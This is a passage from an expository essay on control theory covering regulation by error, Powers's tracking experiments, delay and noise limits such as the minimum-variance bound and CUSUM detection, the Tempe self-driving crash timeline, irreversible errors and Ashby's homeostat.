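This derivation shows that such a regulator works. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a converse for linear systems in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). If a regulator removes the lasting error for a whole class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when the system's components drift slightly, it must use feedback from the regulated quantity and contain a model of the process that generates the disturbances. For constant disturbances that model is a running total, and for a hum at a known frequency it is an oscillator at that frequency.

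The principle answers Ashby's argument about the blocked channel. A regulator can hold the outcome constant without new information as long as the disturbance follows a rule already built into the regulator. The regulator gets the size of the disturbance from the initial errors and its future course from the built-in rule. Conant and Ashby's theorem about models is a separate result, although people easily confuse it with this principle.

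The designer has to know in advance what rule the disturbance will follow. A regulator built for constant disturbances lags behind a disturbance that climbs steadily, and one with an oscillator for a 50-hertz hum does not automatically remove a hum at 60 hertz. The principle does not help with the part of a disturbance that follows no rule, and that part causes error every time it appears.

### Powers's case against taking turns

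Powers, an American control theorist, was one of Ashby's most persistent critics. He founded perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions at internally set levels. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of opening a jar. People manage this even though some lids are tighter than others and nobody can see how tight a lid is. To do so, they must continuously compare the results of their actions with the result they want.

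In *Underpinnings of PCT; Systems Theory and PCT*, a post to an email list, Powers (1994) acknowledges that Ashby's *Design for a Brain* gave him an organized view of how to apply feedback to behaviour. He parted from Ashby when Ashby began to treat behaviour "as if it came in little either-or packages". Powers is harsher in *Objections to PCT Answered* (Cziko and Powers, 1992), where he names Ashby as a main source of the myth that feedback is too slow to control behaviour, and adds that Ashby was a psychiatrist who knew nothing about stabilizing control systems. He says feedback starts the moment an action begins and continues throughout it.

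Powers makes the technical case at more length in "The Cybernetic Revolution in Psychology", a 1976 essay collected in *Living Control Systems*. He criticizes cyberneticists for studying block diagrams when few of them had built a control system and struggled to make it work. He mentions Ashby only in a reference, as an example of the other trails cyberneticists followed after Wiener, many of which Powers considered false. In his own account, a small, steady disturbance moves the controlled quantity slightly, which produces an action that balances the disturbance. As the disturbance grows, the movement grows a little and the action grows with it. Powers concludes that a strong, fast and sensitive control system does not "correct errors" at all, because it never lets the quantity stray far enough to need correcting.

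A fast feedback loop can keep the error small while the disturbance is still growing. If a gust of wind builds up over several seconds to a strength of 100, a fast loop with a gain of 99 keeps the error at about a hundredth of the gust at every moment, so the error never gets much above 1. The usual account, in which an error happens first and the regulator then repairs it, is therefore mistaken. Ashby's phrasing encourages it, because he describes small errors as occurring and *then* giving their information to the regulator.

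In a 1978 paper in *Psychological Review*, Powers explained what goes wrong when calculating a feedback loop step by step, with the regulator responding fully to each error before the next one occurs. With a disturbance of 100 and a gain of 99, the first error of 100 produces a response of −9,900, leaving an error of −9,800. That error produces a response of 970,200, and the errors keep growing. Powers found that such calculations settle only if the loop gain is less than 1, which would make strong feedback look impossible.

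The mistake is to let the output jump instantly to its full value, which no physical device can do. Powers moved the output only a fraction of the way towards that value at each step. With a loop gain of 99, the best fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or one hundredth. The response to the initial error is then −99, and the loop settles in one step at an error of 1, as the algebra of the proportional loop predicts. At fractions above one fiftieth, the errors grow without limit. Making the steps shorter does not help unless the output also moves less in each step.

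None of this refutes Ashby's proof, which does not depend on the disturbance and the response happening in turn. The proof works by finding an outcome and a response that are consistent with each other, as Powers does when he solves his equations. His general formula says that the controlled quantity differs from its undisturbed value by the effect of the disturbance divided by one plus the loop gain. (He counts the gain of an opposing loop as negative, so his version has a minus sign.) This is the proportional loop again, in which different steady disturbances leave different errors. Powers neglects these differences by defining an "ideal" system whose gain is so large that the remaining error can be ignored. This is reasonable for most practical purposes, but that small error still drives the regulator. His complaint about either-or packages is stronger, because Ashby's table takes no account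 of the size of an error.

### Tracking an invisible disturbance

Powers gives the example of a driver in a soundproof car with the windows closed. When a crosswind pushes the car, the driver's arm muscles tighten in step with the wind, though he can neither hear nor feel it. He is only keeping the car in its lane, but to do that he must oppose the wind.

The 1978 paper turns this into an experiment. A practised subject used a control stick to try to keep a short bar of light, which moved up and down a screen, level with the middle row of a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, the computer set the bar's position to the sum of the stick's position and a smoothly varying random number. The subject could sense the random number only by watching the bar. Powers had used regular waves as disturbances in earlier work, but a critic suggested that people were memorizing them, so he switched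 to a random sequence that would take 37,000 hours to repeat, while a typical run lasted a minute.

The root-mean-square error was about 2 per cent of the full scale, and the recorded stick movements almost mirrored the disturbance. The correlation between stick and disturbance was normally above .99 in magnitude, and Powers often reached .998. He estimated the subjects' loop gain to be at least 30. By the proportional formula, a gain of 30 would leave about 3 per cent of a steady disturbance uncorrected.

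These correlations are impressive, but .99 leaves more error than it seems to. Because the bar's position was the sum of the stick and the disturbance, a correlation of .99 means the bar still varied at least 14 per cent as much as the disturbance. At .998 the figure is about 6 per cent. Both exceed the 3 per cent expected from the gain, probably because the disturbance kept changing and human hands respond with a delay and are not perfectly steady. Powers describes typical runs by practised subjects, not averages across a sample, so the experiments are better evidence of what people can do than of how they differ.

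The bar's position had a correlation of less than .1 with both the disturbance and the movements of the stick, and a practised subject often brought the correlation to zero to two significant figures. Yet the bar was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance. Powers points out that researchers running an ordinary psychological experiment would have dismissed the bar as irrelevant to the subject's behaviour.

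This is compatible with Ashby's claim that the errors must carry the information, though at first it seems to contradict it. In a purely proportional loop without delay, the bar's movement would be a scaled-down copy of the disturbance, and the correlation would be exactly 1. But Powers's data suggested that the stick's position depended on the accumulated error, which is integral action. In an integral loop, the error follows the *rate of change* of the disturbance. At the top of a swing, the disturbance is largest but hardly changing, so the error is close to zero. The error peaks as the disturbance passes through its middle value, where it changes fastest. Over many swings, the correlation between error and disturbance tends to zero, while the running total of the errors still tracks the disturbance closely. The information reached the subject through the bar's history, which a comparison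 of simultaneous values doesn't detect.

Another version of the task tested this dependence. The screen showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance, and one stick moved all of them, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects chose one bar and held it still while the rest wandered. They lost control of it when cardboard covered it, but covering the other bars had no effect. Subjects could also keep two bars level with each other, or three in a straight line, but they could control only one such feature at a time because the stick moved in only one dimension. These results illustrate both of Ashby's requirements, a channel for information and enough variety of response.

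In another variation, Powers made the stick's effect on the bar three times as strong near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most subjects noticed nothing, and their error remained at about 2 per cent. They automatically made larger movements where the stick had less effect. This is a practical advantage of working from error. The subjects only had to keep moving the stick until the bar looked right, whereas a regulator that sensed the random number directly would have needed to know exactly how the stick affected the bar to choose the right response.

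Cziko and Powers describe a demonstration that compares the two methods. People see the disturbance on the screen, but not the bar, and must judge where to hold the stick to keep the bar still. Even after much practice, with a chance to study their results after each run, their errors are about ten times as large as when they see only the bar. The report is informal, but it counts against Conant and Ashby's description of regulation by error as "demonstrably inferior". Sensing the cause is better in principle, but only if the regulator knows precisely what its own actions will do.

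People had time to keep up in all of these tasks. Powers smoothed the disturbance so that it contained little above 0.2 cycles a second, or one full swing every five seconds. He says a good control system never lets the quantity stray far, except when a disturbance is "larger and faster than it can cope with".

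## What always gets through: delay, surprise and noise

The random sequence in Powers's tracking experiments was too long to memorize, but it was easy to predict over short periods. Because Powers had smoothed it, its value at one moment was a good predictor of its value a fraction of a second later, when the subject's hand responded. If it had jumped to a new random value sixty times a second, each hand movement would have opposed a value that had already changed.

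This suggests a version of Ashby's claim that is consistent with the success of feedback. An error-driven regulator can make errors very small, and with integral action it can remove a constant disturbance completely, but it cannot remove the part of a disturbance that was unpredictable one delay earlier. The *delay* is the time from the start of a deviation until the correction takes effect, including the time to notice, decide and act.

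Error gets through only when delay and surprise occur together. A regulator with a built-in model of a 50-hertz hum can act half a second late and still cancel the hum, once it has locked on. An ideal regulator that acted instantly could cancel even a completely random disturbance. Real regulators always have some delay, and most real disturbances are partly unpredictable.

### A correction that comes late

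Suppose that a disturbance of 10 arrives suddenly and stays, and that each correction reaches the outcome one step after the error that prompted it. If the regulator corrects the full error, the errors run

10, 0, 0, 0, …

The first error is out of the regulator's reach, because nothing has yet happened for it to respond to. With a delay of *n* steps, the error lasts at least *n* steps. For a delay of five, the best possible sequence is

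10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, …

If the harm grows with both the size and the duration of the error, the unavoidable harm is 10 × *n*. A shorter delay would lower it, but a stronger heater or a more precise thermometer would not.

The designer could make the first error smaller by applying a constant correction of −5. The error would then be only 5 when the disturbance arrived. But the outcome would be off by −5 whenever the disturbance was absent, so this makes sense only if the disturbance is common or its first effect is very harmful.

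### The minimum-variance bound

Most disturbances keep changing, so a single jump is too simple a model. Control engineers often describe a disturbance as the accumulated effect of many small shocks:

d(t) = a(t) + ψ₁a(t−1) + ψ₂a(t−2) + …

Here a(*t*) is the new shock at time *t*, and ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are the fractions of each shock that remain after one step, two steps and so on. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance σ².

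With a delay of *n* steps, the correction at time *t* can depend only on shocks that are at least *n* steps old. At best, it cancels everything those old shocks contribute. The newer shocks are independent of anything the regulator could have used, so their effects remain in full:

variance of the outcome ≥ (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψₙ₋₁²) × σ².

In *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, Harris and Seppala credit this minimum-variance bound to 1967 work by the control theorist Karl Åström. The bound depends on the delay and the disturbance, but not on how the designer tunes the regulator.

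The bound has a simple form when the disturbance keeps a fixed fraction φ of its value at each step and a new shock is added. Then ψ₁ is φ, ψ₂ is φ², and so on. Without regulation, the variance of the outcome is σ² ÷ (1 − φ²). The sum in the bound comes to σ² × (1 − φ²ⁿ) ÷ (1 − φ²). The share of the variance that a perfectly designed regulator could remove is therefore

φ²ⁿ.

| Fraction kept at each step (φ) | Delay of 1 step | Delay of 2 steps | Delay of 5 steps | Delay of 10 steps |
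|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages make regulation look better than it is, because variance is measured in squared units. With φ = 0.9 and a delay of one step, regulation removes 81 per cent of the variance, but the root-mean-square error is still 44 per cent of its unregulated size. With a delay of ten steps, the error is 94 per cent of its unregulated size.

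How much harm a delay does depends on how long disturbances last. A delay of ten steps is tolerable when φ is 0.99 but makes regulation nearly impossible when φ is 0.9. When φ is 0, each disturbance is unrelated to the one before, so the regulator is like Ashby's doctor on an ordinary day, giving each patient the previous patient's treatment.

To reach the bound, the regulator must calculate the disturbance from *n* steps ago by subtracting its own correction from the error at that time. It then cancels only the fraction φⁿ that is expected to remain. Cancelling all of an old disturbance can increase the variance. When φ is 0, it doubles the variance, because the outcome then contains both the new disturbance and an unnecessary correction for the old one. When φ is 0.9 and the delay is ten steps, it raises the variance by 30 per cent. With the same φ and a delay of one step, however, full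 cancellation leaves 20 per cent of the variance, while the best possible correction leaves 19 per cent, so a designer who doesn't know φ loses very little.

Engineers in process industries use the bound to judge control loops. Harris's index is one minus the ratio of the minimum variance to the actual variance, so it is 0 when a loop performs as well as its delay allows and near 1 when it performs far worse. As Harris and Seppala explain, an engineer who knows the delay can estimate this index from ordinary operating records, without experimenting on the plant, because no feedback controller can alter the early effects of a shock. A quick test is to check whether errors separated by at least the delay are correlated. In a loop at the minimum they are not, so a better regulator could have removed any pattern in the errors that lasts longer than the delay.

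A loop can score perfectly and still be unacceptable. Retuning won't help then, so the engineer has to shorten the delay or change the disturbances, for example by mixing raw materials more evenly before they enter the plant.

Many real loops cannot reach the bound. A regulator that reached it might require large, abrupt changes in a valve or heater, and might perform badly if the engineer's model of the plant were slightly wrong. Some plants also respond in the wrong direction at first, which raises the minimum further. For these reasons, engineers often choose a less strict standard in which errors fade gradually after the delay.

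### Why more gain does not help

A higher gain reduces the error in a proportional loop without delay, but a high gain increases it when corrections come late.

Consider a loop in which the correction changes at each step by *k* times the error of *n* steps ago. This is a delayed version of the integral action that removes constant disturbances. While the disturbance stays constant, the error follows the rule

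e(t) = e(t−1) − k × e(t−n).

With a delay of one step and *k* = 1, a disturbance of 10 causes a single error of 10 and then none. With a delay of two steps and the same *k*, the errors run

10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0, …

and the cycle never ends. When the error first reaches zero, the response to the second 10 is still on its way, and it pushes the outcome down to −10. People do the same at a shower with a long pipe when they keep turning the tap because the hotter water hasn't arrived yet.

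At the edge of stability, the errors form a steady cycle of this kind. Substituting e(t) = zᵗ, where *z* is a complex number of absolute value 1, turns the rule into

zⁿ − zⁿ⁻¹ + k = 0.

The smallest positive *k* with such a solution is

k = 2 sin(π ÷ (2(2n − 1))),

and the loop is stable only below it. At a delay of ten steps this limit is about 0.165, and one full cycle at the limit takes 38 steps.

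| Delay | *k* must stay below | Largest *k* with no overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 steps | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| 10 steps | 0.165 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the largest *k* at which the outcome approaches its target without crossing it. With a delay of ten steps, a regulator using that *k* takes 44 steps to bring an error of 10 below 1. The delay prevents any correction for the first ten steps, and it also slows the correction that follows, because the regulator must use a smaller *k* to avoid overshooting.

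This qualifies Powers's complaint about step-by-step calculations of feedback. Such calculations do mislead when an output builds up gradually. But when none of the output reaches the outcome for a full step, the growing errors they show are real, up to the limit of the regulator's power.

The limit on *k* applies to this simple rule, not to every regulator. A regulator that keeps track of corrections that have not yet taken effect can subtract them before it acts, so it doesn't correct the same error twice. With a delay of two steps, it could cut the errors to 10, 10, 0, 0 and so on. To do this, it must know accurately how strongly and how late its own actions take effect, knowledge that Powers's subjects did without when they watched only the bar. Even with perfect knowledge, the minimum-variance bound would still apply.

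### Suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

With *k* = 1, the outcome of the one-step loop at each step is the present disturbance minus the previous one. A disturbance that arrives and stays constant therefore causes an error for only one step. But if the disturbance flips between 10 and −10 at every step, the errors flip between 20 and −20, twice as large as they would be without a regulator.

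Engineers describe this with the *sensitivity* S, the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback, for a disturbance at a given frequency. An S of 0.1 means the regulator removes nine tenths of the error, and an S of 2 means the regulator doubles it. The sensitivities for delays of one step are as follows.

| Length of one full swing | S with *k* = 1 | S with *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
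| 60 steps | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 12 steps | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 6 steps | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 3 steps | 1.73 | 1.31 |
| 2 steps | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The gentler regulator amplifies the fastest swings less, but it also suppresses the slow ones less. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, found that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. In a loop that works in steps, ln S averages zero over all frequencies up to one full swing every two steps. Since ln S is negative where the regulator suppresses a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one, suppression at some frequencies must be balanced by amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere.

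The result holds only if the loop is linear, has components that do not change over time, is stable with the feedback on, and includes at least one step of delay. The system must also not run away without feedback. If it does, the average of ln S is positive, and *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) identifies these runaway tendencies as what determines the constraint. If a deviation would double at each step without correction, the average of ln S is ln 2, so a regulator that keeps the system stable must amplify disturbances by a factor of two on average.

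A similar result holds in continuous time, provided that the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. The integral of ln S over all frequencies is zero when the system is stable without feedback, and positive when it is not. Emami-Naeini and de Roover relate this constraint to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it. An ideal integral regulator with no delay does not meet the high-frequency condition, and would suppress every frequency and amplify none, but real sensors, motors and heaters add lags that rule this out. A designer can sometimes spread the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies where disturbances are rare, but real equipment behaves predictably only over a limited range.

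Bode's integral also explains the bottom row of the table of removable variance. A disturbance with φ = 0 contains all frequencies equally, so the regulator multiplies its variance by the average of S². If the average of ln S is zero, the average of S² cannot be less than one. Against such a disturbance, a linear regulator therefore adds at least as much variance at high frequencies as it removes at low ones. When slow swings make up most of the disturbance, as in Powers's experiments, the regulator removes much more variance than it adds.

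### How much a late or noisy reading is worth

The theorem that each bit of feedback information removes at most one extra bit of entropy can also be used to measure the effect of delay. Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, illustrate the theorem with a system that has two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without information, the uncertainty stays at one bit whichever the controller does. A controller that reads the state perfectly gains one bit, and by flipping the state whenever it is 1, it always ends at 0. Now suppose that the state changes by itself with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A reading that is one step old then carries only 0.53 bits about the present state, and one that is ten steps old carries less than 0.01 bits, which is hardly better than having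 no sensor. A sensor that gave the wrong answer one time in ten would lose as much information as a delay of one step, so delay and noise can be measured on the same scale. But because the theorem counts entropy, it shares the weakness of Ashby's measure in systems where size matters.

### Telling an error from noise

Noise also causes delay. When a thermometer reads half a degree low, the flask may be cold or the reading may only be a random fluctuation. A regulator that responds to every reading turns these fluctuations into real errors.

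In the integral loop with a one-step delay, suppose each reading contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without any disturbance, the outcome then has a variance of *k* ÷ (2 − *k*). With *k* = 1, the regulator removes a constant disturbance of 10 in one step, apart from noise, but its responses to the noise keep moving the outcome up and down with a standard deviation of 1. With *k* = 0.1, that standard deviation falls to 0.23, but the regulator takes 22 steps to bring the error from 10 to below 1 because it averages over more readings before it responds fully.

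The same problem arises when a regulator makes a single decision, such as sounding an alarm or stopping a machine. Statisticians study this as *quickest change detection*. Readings arrive one at a time from a known distribution, which changes at an unknown moment to another known distribution. The detector should raise the alarm soon after the change without raising too many false alarms.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method for detecting a change that is still standard. It scores each reading by the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is after the change than before. For an upward shift of one standard deviation, the score is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its normal average, minus one half. The detector keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative,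 and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold.

Before the change, the average score is −0.5, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average score is 0.5 and the total climbs. A threshold of about 7.4 gives one false alarm in 10,000 readings, and the climbing total takes about 15 readings to reach it. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner, but chance runs of high readings would reach it more often.

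In 1971 Gary Lorden found how good any detector could be. He measured a detector by its mean delay in the worst case, and as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out, his worst case covers both the moment of the change and the readings that came before it. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading.

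*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives a formula for CUSUM in which the information per reading is the average score after the change, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a shift of θ standard deviations in normally distributed readings, this is θ² ÷ 2. A shift half as large therefore provides a quarter of the information per reading and takes about four times as long to detect.

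With one false alarm in 10,000 readings, the logarithm is 9.2. The formula then gives a delay of about 18 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and about 74 for half that shift, but both are overestimates. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes the CUSUM detector's delays numerically and checks some of them by simulation.

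| Size of shift, in standard deviations | One false alarm in 100 readings | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | Formula for one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 30.6 | 48.6 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 243 | 605 | 1,842 |

Moustakides proved in 1986 that no detector with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case mean delay than CUSUM, provided the readings are independent and their distributions are known.

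The formula is better at predicting how the delay grows. For a shift of one standard deviation, it predicts that making false alarms ten times rarer adds 4.6 readings to the delay, and the computed delay rises by 4.6 between the last two false-alarm rates. For half that shift, the formula gives 18.4 and the computed increase is 18.1. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) found the same pattern in readings that depended on earlier ones, where the true delay differed from the formula's value by a constant amount.

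A designer can therefore make false alarms much rarer with little added delay when a change is obvious. Going from one false alarm in 100 readings to one in 10,000 delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only nine readings. For a shift a tenth that size, it adds about 550. Faint changes are the difficult ones, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes. For a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation, a detector that raises one false alarm in 100 readings takes 94 readings to respond, which is about when it would have sounded without any change.

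The designer rarely knows the size of the change in advance. Lorden showed that a detector can consider many possible sizes at once and still match the formula for each as false alarms become very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. Such a detector needs more computation and, with realistic rates of false alarm, takes somewhat longer to detect a change.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal when the change comes after a long period of repeated false alarms, and it can then be slightly faster than CUSUM. Moustakides and colleagues compared the two at a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 readings. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay was 14.3 readings with CUSUM and 14.2 with Shiryaev–Roberts. For a shift a hundredth of that size, the delays were 4,713 and 3,961 readings. The choice of method thus matters mainly for changes that any method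 takes a long time to find.

More frequent readings can shorten the delay in seconds, but only if they bring new information. Ten readings in one second provide ten readings' worth of information if their noise is independent, but may provide little more than one reading's worth if the same fluctuation affects them all.

### The pause in the Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had programmed the car to pause for one second before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. Braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash.

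The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the timeline from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 seconds | The system classifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay where she is. |
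| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 seconds | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 seconds | The system classifies her as an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system places her fully in the car's path and recognizes an emergency. The pause begins. |
| 0.2 seconds | The pause ends. An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually. |
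| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer. |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | The operator brakes. |

The pause took up one second of the last 1.2 before the impact. In that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the system did not alert her when the pause began. According to the NTSB, she had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before the impact.

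The pause was only partly to blame. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The system also had a rule against full braking when braking could not prevent a collision, so even without the pause it would not have braked hard at 1.2 seconds.

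Even without the pause and the rule, the system would have had little time left. The car was travelling at 43 miles an hour, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop, and a second limit controlled how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation with both limits puts the impact speed between 30 and 35 miles an hour, instead of the actual 39. The lower speed might have improved her chances somewhat, but an earlier response would have improved them much more.

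Most of the delay came before the pause. For 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, the system failed to recognize that the woman was crossing the road. It did not provide for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her. Each new classification therefore started with almost no evidence about her movement, although the sensors had been tracking her steadily for seconds. A CUSUM detector that reset its total to zero every few readings would have the same defect.

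Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements. In many of those 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear of it. In the other three, the car hit her at less than ten miles an hour. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so they probably overstate how well the system would have done on a dark road. They still show that the car already had equipment that could respond quickly to a hazard.

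The crash also shows that avoiding false alarms has a downside even for regulators that are not error-driven. The car's sensors detected the woman before the car hit her, as a mouse smells a cat before the cat strikes. The system had information about the cause, but it still had to determine whether the evidence was good enough to act on before irreversible harm occurred.

After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in stages and then removed it. It also made the system keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The company told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 miles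 an hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

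## Errors that cannot be undone

Ashby defended regulation by error on the grounds that harm often comes in degrees, so small errors can supply the information that prevents large ones. But a self-driving car that learned about pedestrians only by hitting them would have no small errors to learn from. Ashby recognized this limit, writing that where states divide sharply into normal and lethal, an undesirable state is "wholly incompatible with regulation". Most real dangers are harder to reverse than an animal's thirst but easier to reverse than a collision with a pedestrian. How much an error-driven regulator can do about them depends on how far the outcome still is from the point of no return when the regulator notices a deviation, and how fast it is approaching that point.

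### States that a system never leaves

Ashby calls a set of states a *stable region* if a system that enters it can never leave. A stable region with only one state is a state of equilibrium, also known as an *absorbing state*. His example is an insect that wanders until it lands on a fly-paper. The definition applies whether the outcome is good or bad, and the person who hung up the fly-paper wants the insect to end up there.

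An error is irreversible when the system enters a stable region that lies wholly outside the acceptable set and no action by the regulator can get it out. Whether an error is irreversible therefore depends on what the regulator can do. A car that has sunk into mud is stuck for good if its driver has only the engine, but not if a neighbour can pull it out with a tractor.

Whether an error can be undone also depends on which variables count as the outcome. Ashby describes a gas-heated incubator in which a capsule swells as the air warms and so turns down the flame. If the outcome is the air temperature, the incubator can recover from any overheating that leaves the equipment intact. But a few hot hours may kill the embryos, and if the outcome is whether the eggs hatch, that error is permanent even though the thermostat later restores the right temperature.

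Even a small chance of entering such a state matters if it recurs. In one of Ashby's examples, a machine has a one-in-two chance of entering an absorbing state at each step, so it takes two steps on average to get there. With a chance of *p* at each step, the average is 1 ÷ *p* steps. If a regulator has one chance in a thousand of a fatal error each day, it has a 63 per cent chance of making one within a thousand days, however well it performs on the other days. It can avoid an eventual fatal error only if the daily chance keeps falling. If that chance started at one in a thousand and halved every day, the chance of ever making a fatal error would stay below one in 500.

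### How long there is to act

Suppose that a deviation grows in proportion to its size, as a fire or an infection may do in its early stages. If it grows at rate *g* from the smallest size that the regulator can detect, its size after time *t* is

detectable size × eᵍᵗ.

Setting this equal to the fatal size gives the time available:

time available = ln(fatal size ÷ detectable size) ÷ g.

The regulator's total delay, counted from when a deviation becomes detectable, must be shorter than the time the deviation then takes to become fatal. If the deviation doubles every minute and the fatal size is 1,000 times the detectable size, the regulator has about ten minutes. A detector ten times as sensitive would add only 3.3 minutes.

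| Time for the deviation to double | Fatal size 1,000 times the detectable size | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5.0 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| 1 minute | 10.0 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 19.9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 19.9 minutes | 26.6 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

Halving the growth rate doubles the time available. In the middle row, that adds as much time as making the detector a thousand times as sensitive. Any extra readings the detector takes to avoid a false alarm use up part of the same few minutes.

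For most of this time the deviation looks harmless. Five minutes before the end it has reached only 3 per cent of the fatal size, and one minute before the end it has reached half. People who judge the danger by the deviation's present size will therefore tend to overestimate how much time they have left.

The formula also assumes that the regulator can reverse any deviation smaller than the fatal size, but it may not be powerful enough. Suppose the smallest detectable deviation is 1 unit, the fatal size is 1,000, the deviation again doubles every minute, and the regulator can remove at most 100 units a minute. Above 144 units, the deviation grows by more than 100 units a minute, so it keeps growing even with the regulator at full power. The deviation reaches that size after 7.2 minutes. After that, this regulator cannot reverse the error, although the damage is still nearly three minutes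 away.

How much time a more sensitive detector adds depends on how the deviation grows. If a deviation becomes fatal at 1,000 times the smallest detectable size and grows at a constant speed, it spends nearly all its time far above the detectable size, so a detector ten times as sensitive adds less than 0.1% to the time available for acting. If its speed instead rises with the square of its size, it spends most of its time small, and the same improvement makes the available time about ten times as long. If the outcome jumps from normal to fatal in one step, an error-driven regulator has no time to act, however fast or sensitive it is.

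### The homeostat

A fast, strong feedback loop can do harm if someone connects it the wrong way round. When an aircraft rolls to the right, its automatic pilot must move the ailerons to roll it back to the left. If the connection were reversed, the automatic pilot would increase the roll and, as Ashby notes in *Design for a Brain*, keep doing so to the very end.

In the book, Ashby asks how an animal gets such connections right when nobody makes them for it. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, stalk it or walk almost into it. Later it settles at a distance where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby explained this with a second feedback loop that acts on the first. The first loop responds to disturbances using whatever settings it has. If an essential variable still goes past a limit, the second loop changes those settings blindly until the variable is back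 within the limit. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

He built a machine, the *homeostat*, to test the idea. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet on top and puts out a current proportional to how far the magnet has turned from its central position. The current goes to the other three units, where it pushes on their magnets. Components in each unit set the direction and strength of the incoming pushes. With some settings, a displaced magnet returns to the centre, but with others the magnets drive one another outwards faster and faster.

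Each unit also has a rotating switch with 25 positions, each of which gives different settings. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so the next position is no more likely to be right than the last. The four switches together give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and its unit's switch starts moving, one position every two or three seconds, until the magnet comes back.

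In a test with one unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the magnet ran away from the centre. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he had not thought of doing until after he had built the machine. The homeostat became unstable, searched, and found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the homeostat became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

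Ashby also trained the homeostat to move its second magnet in the opposite direction to the first. Whenever he pushed the first magnet and the second moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing the third magnet to an extreme position, which set off a search. After two punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it did so again in two further tests. These are individual recordings, so they show that the machine could adapt but not how reliably.

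The homeostat's mistakes did no lasting harm because a magnet that had swung too far could always swing back. Ashby goes further and says that an ultrastable pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". Suppose that half the possible settings are right and each trial takes two or three seconds, as in the homeostat. One time in eight, the first three trials will all be wrong, and the aircraft will roll further over for six to nine seconds. At high altitude it might recover, but just after take-off it probably would not.

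### Trials that are themselves fatal

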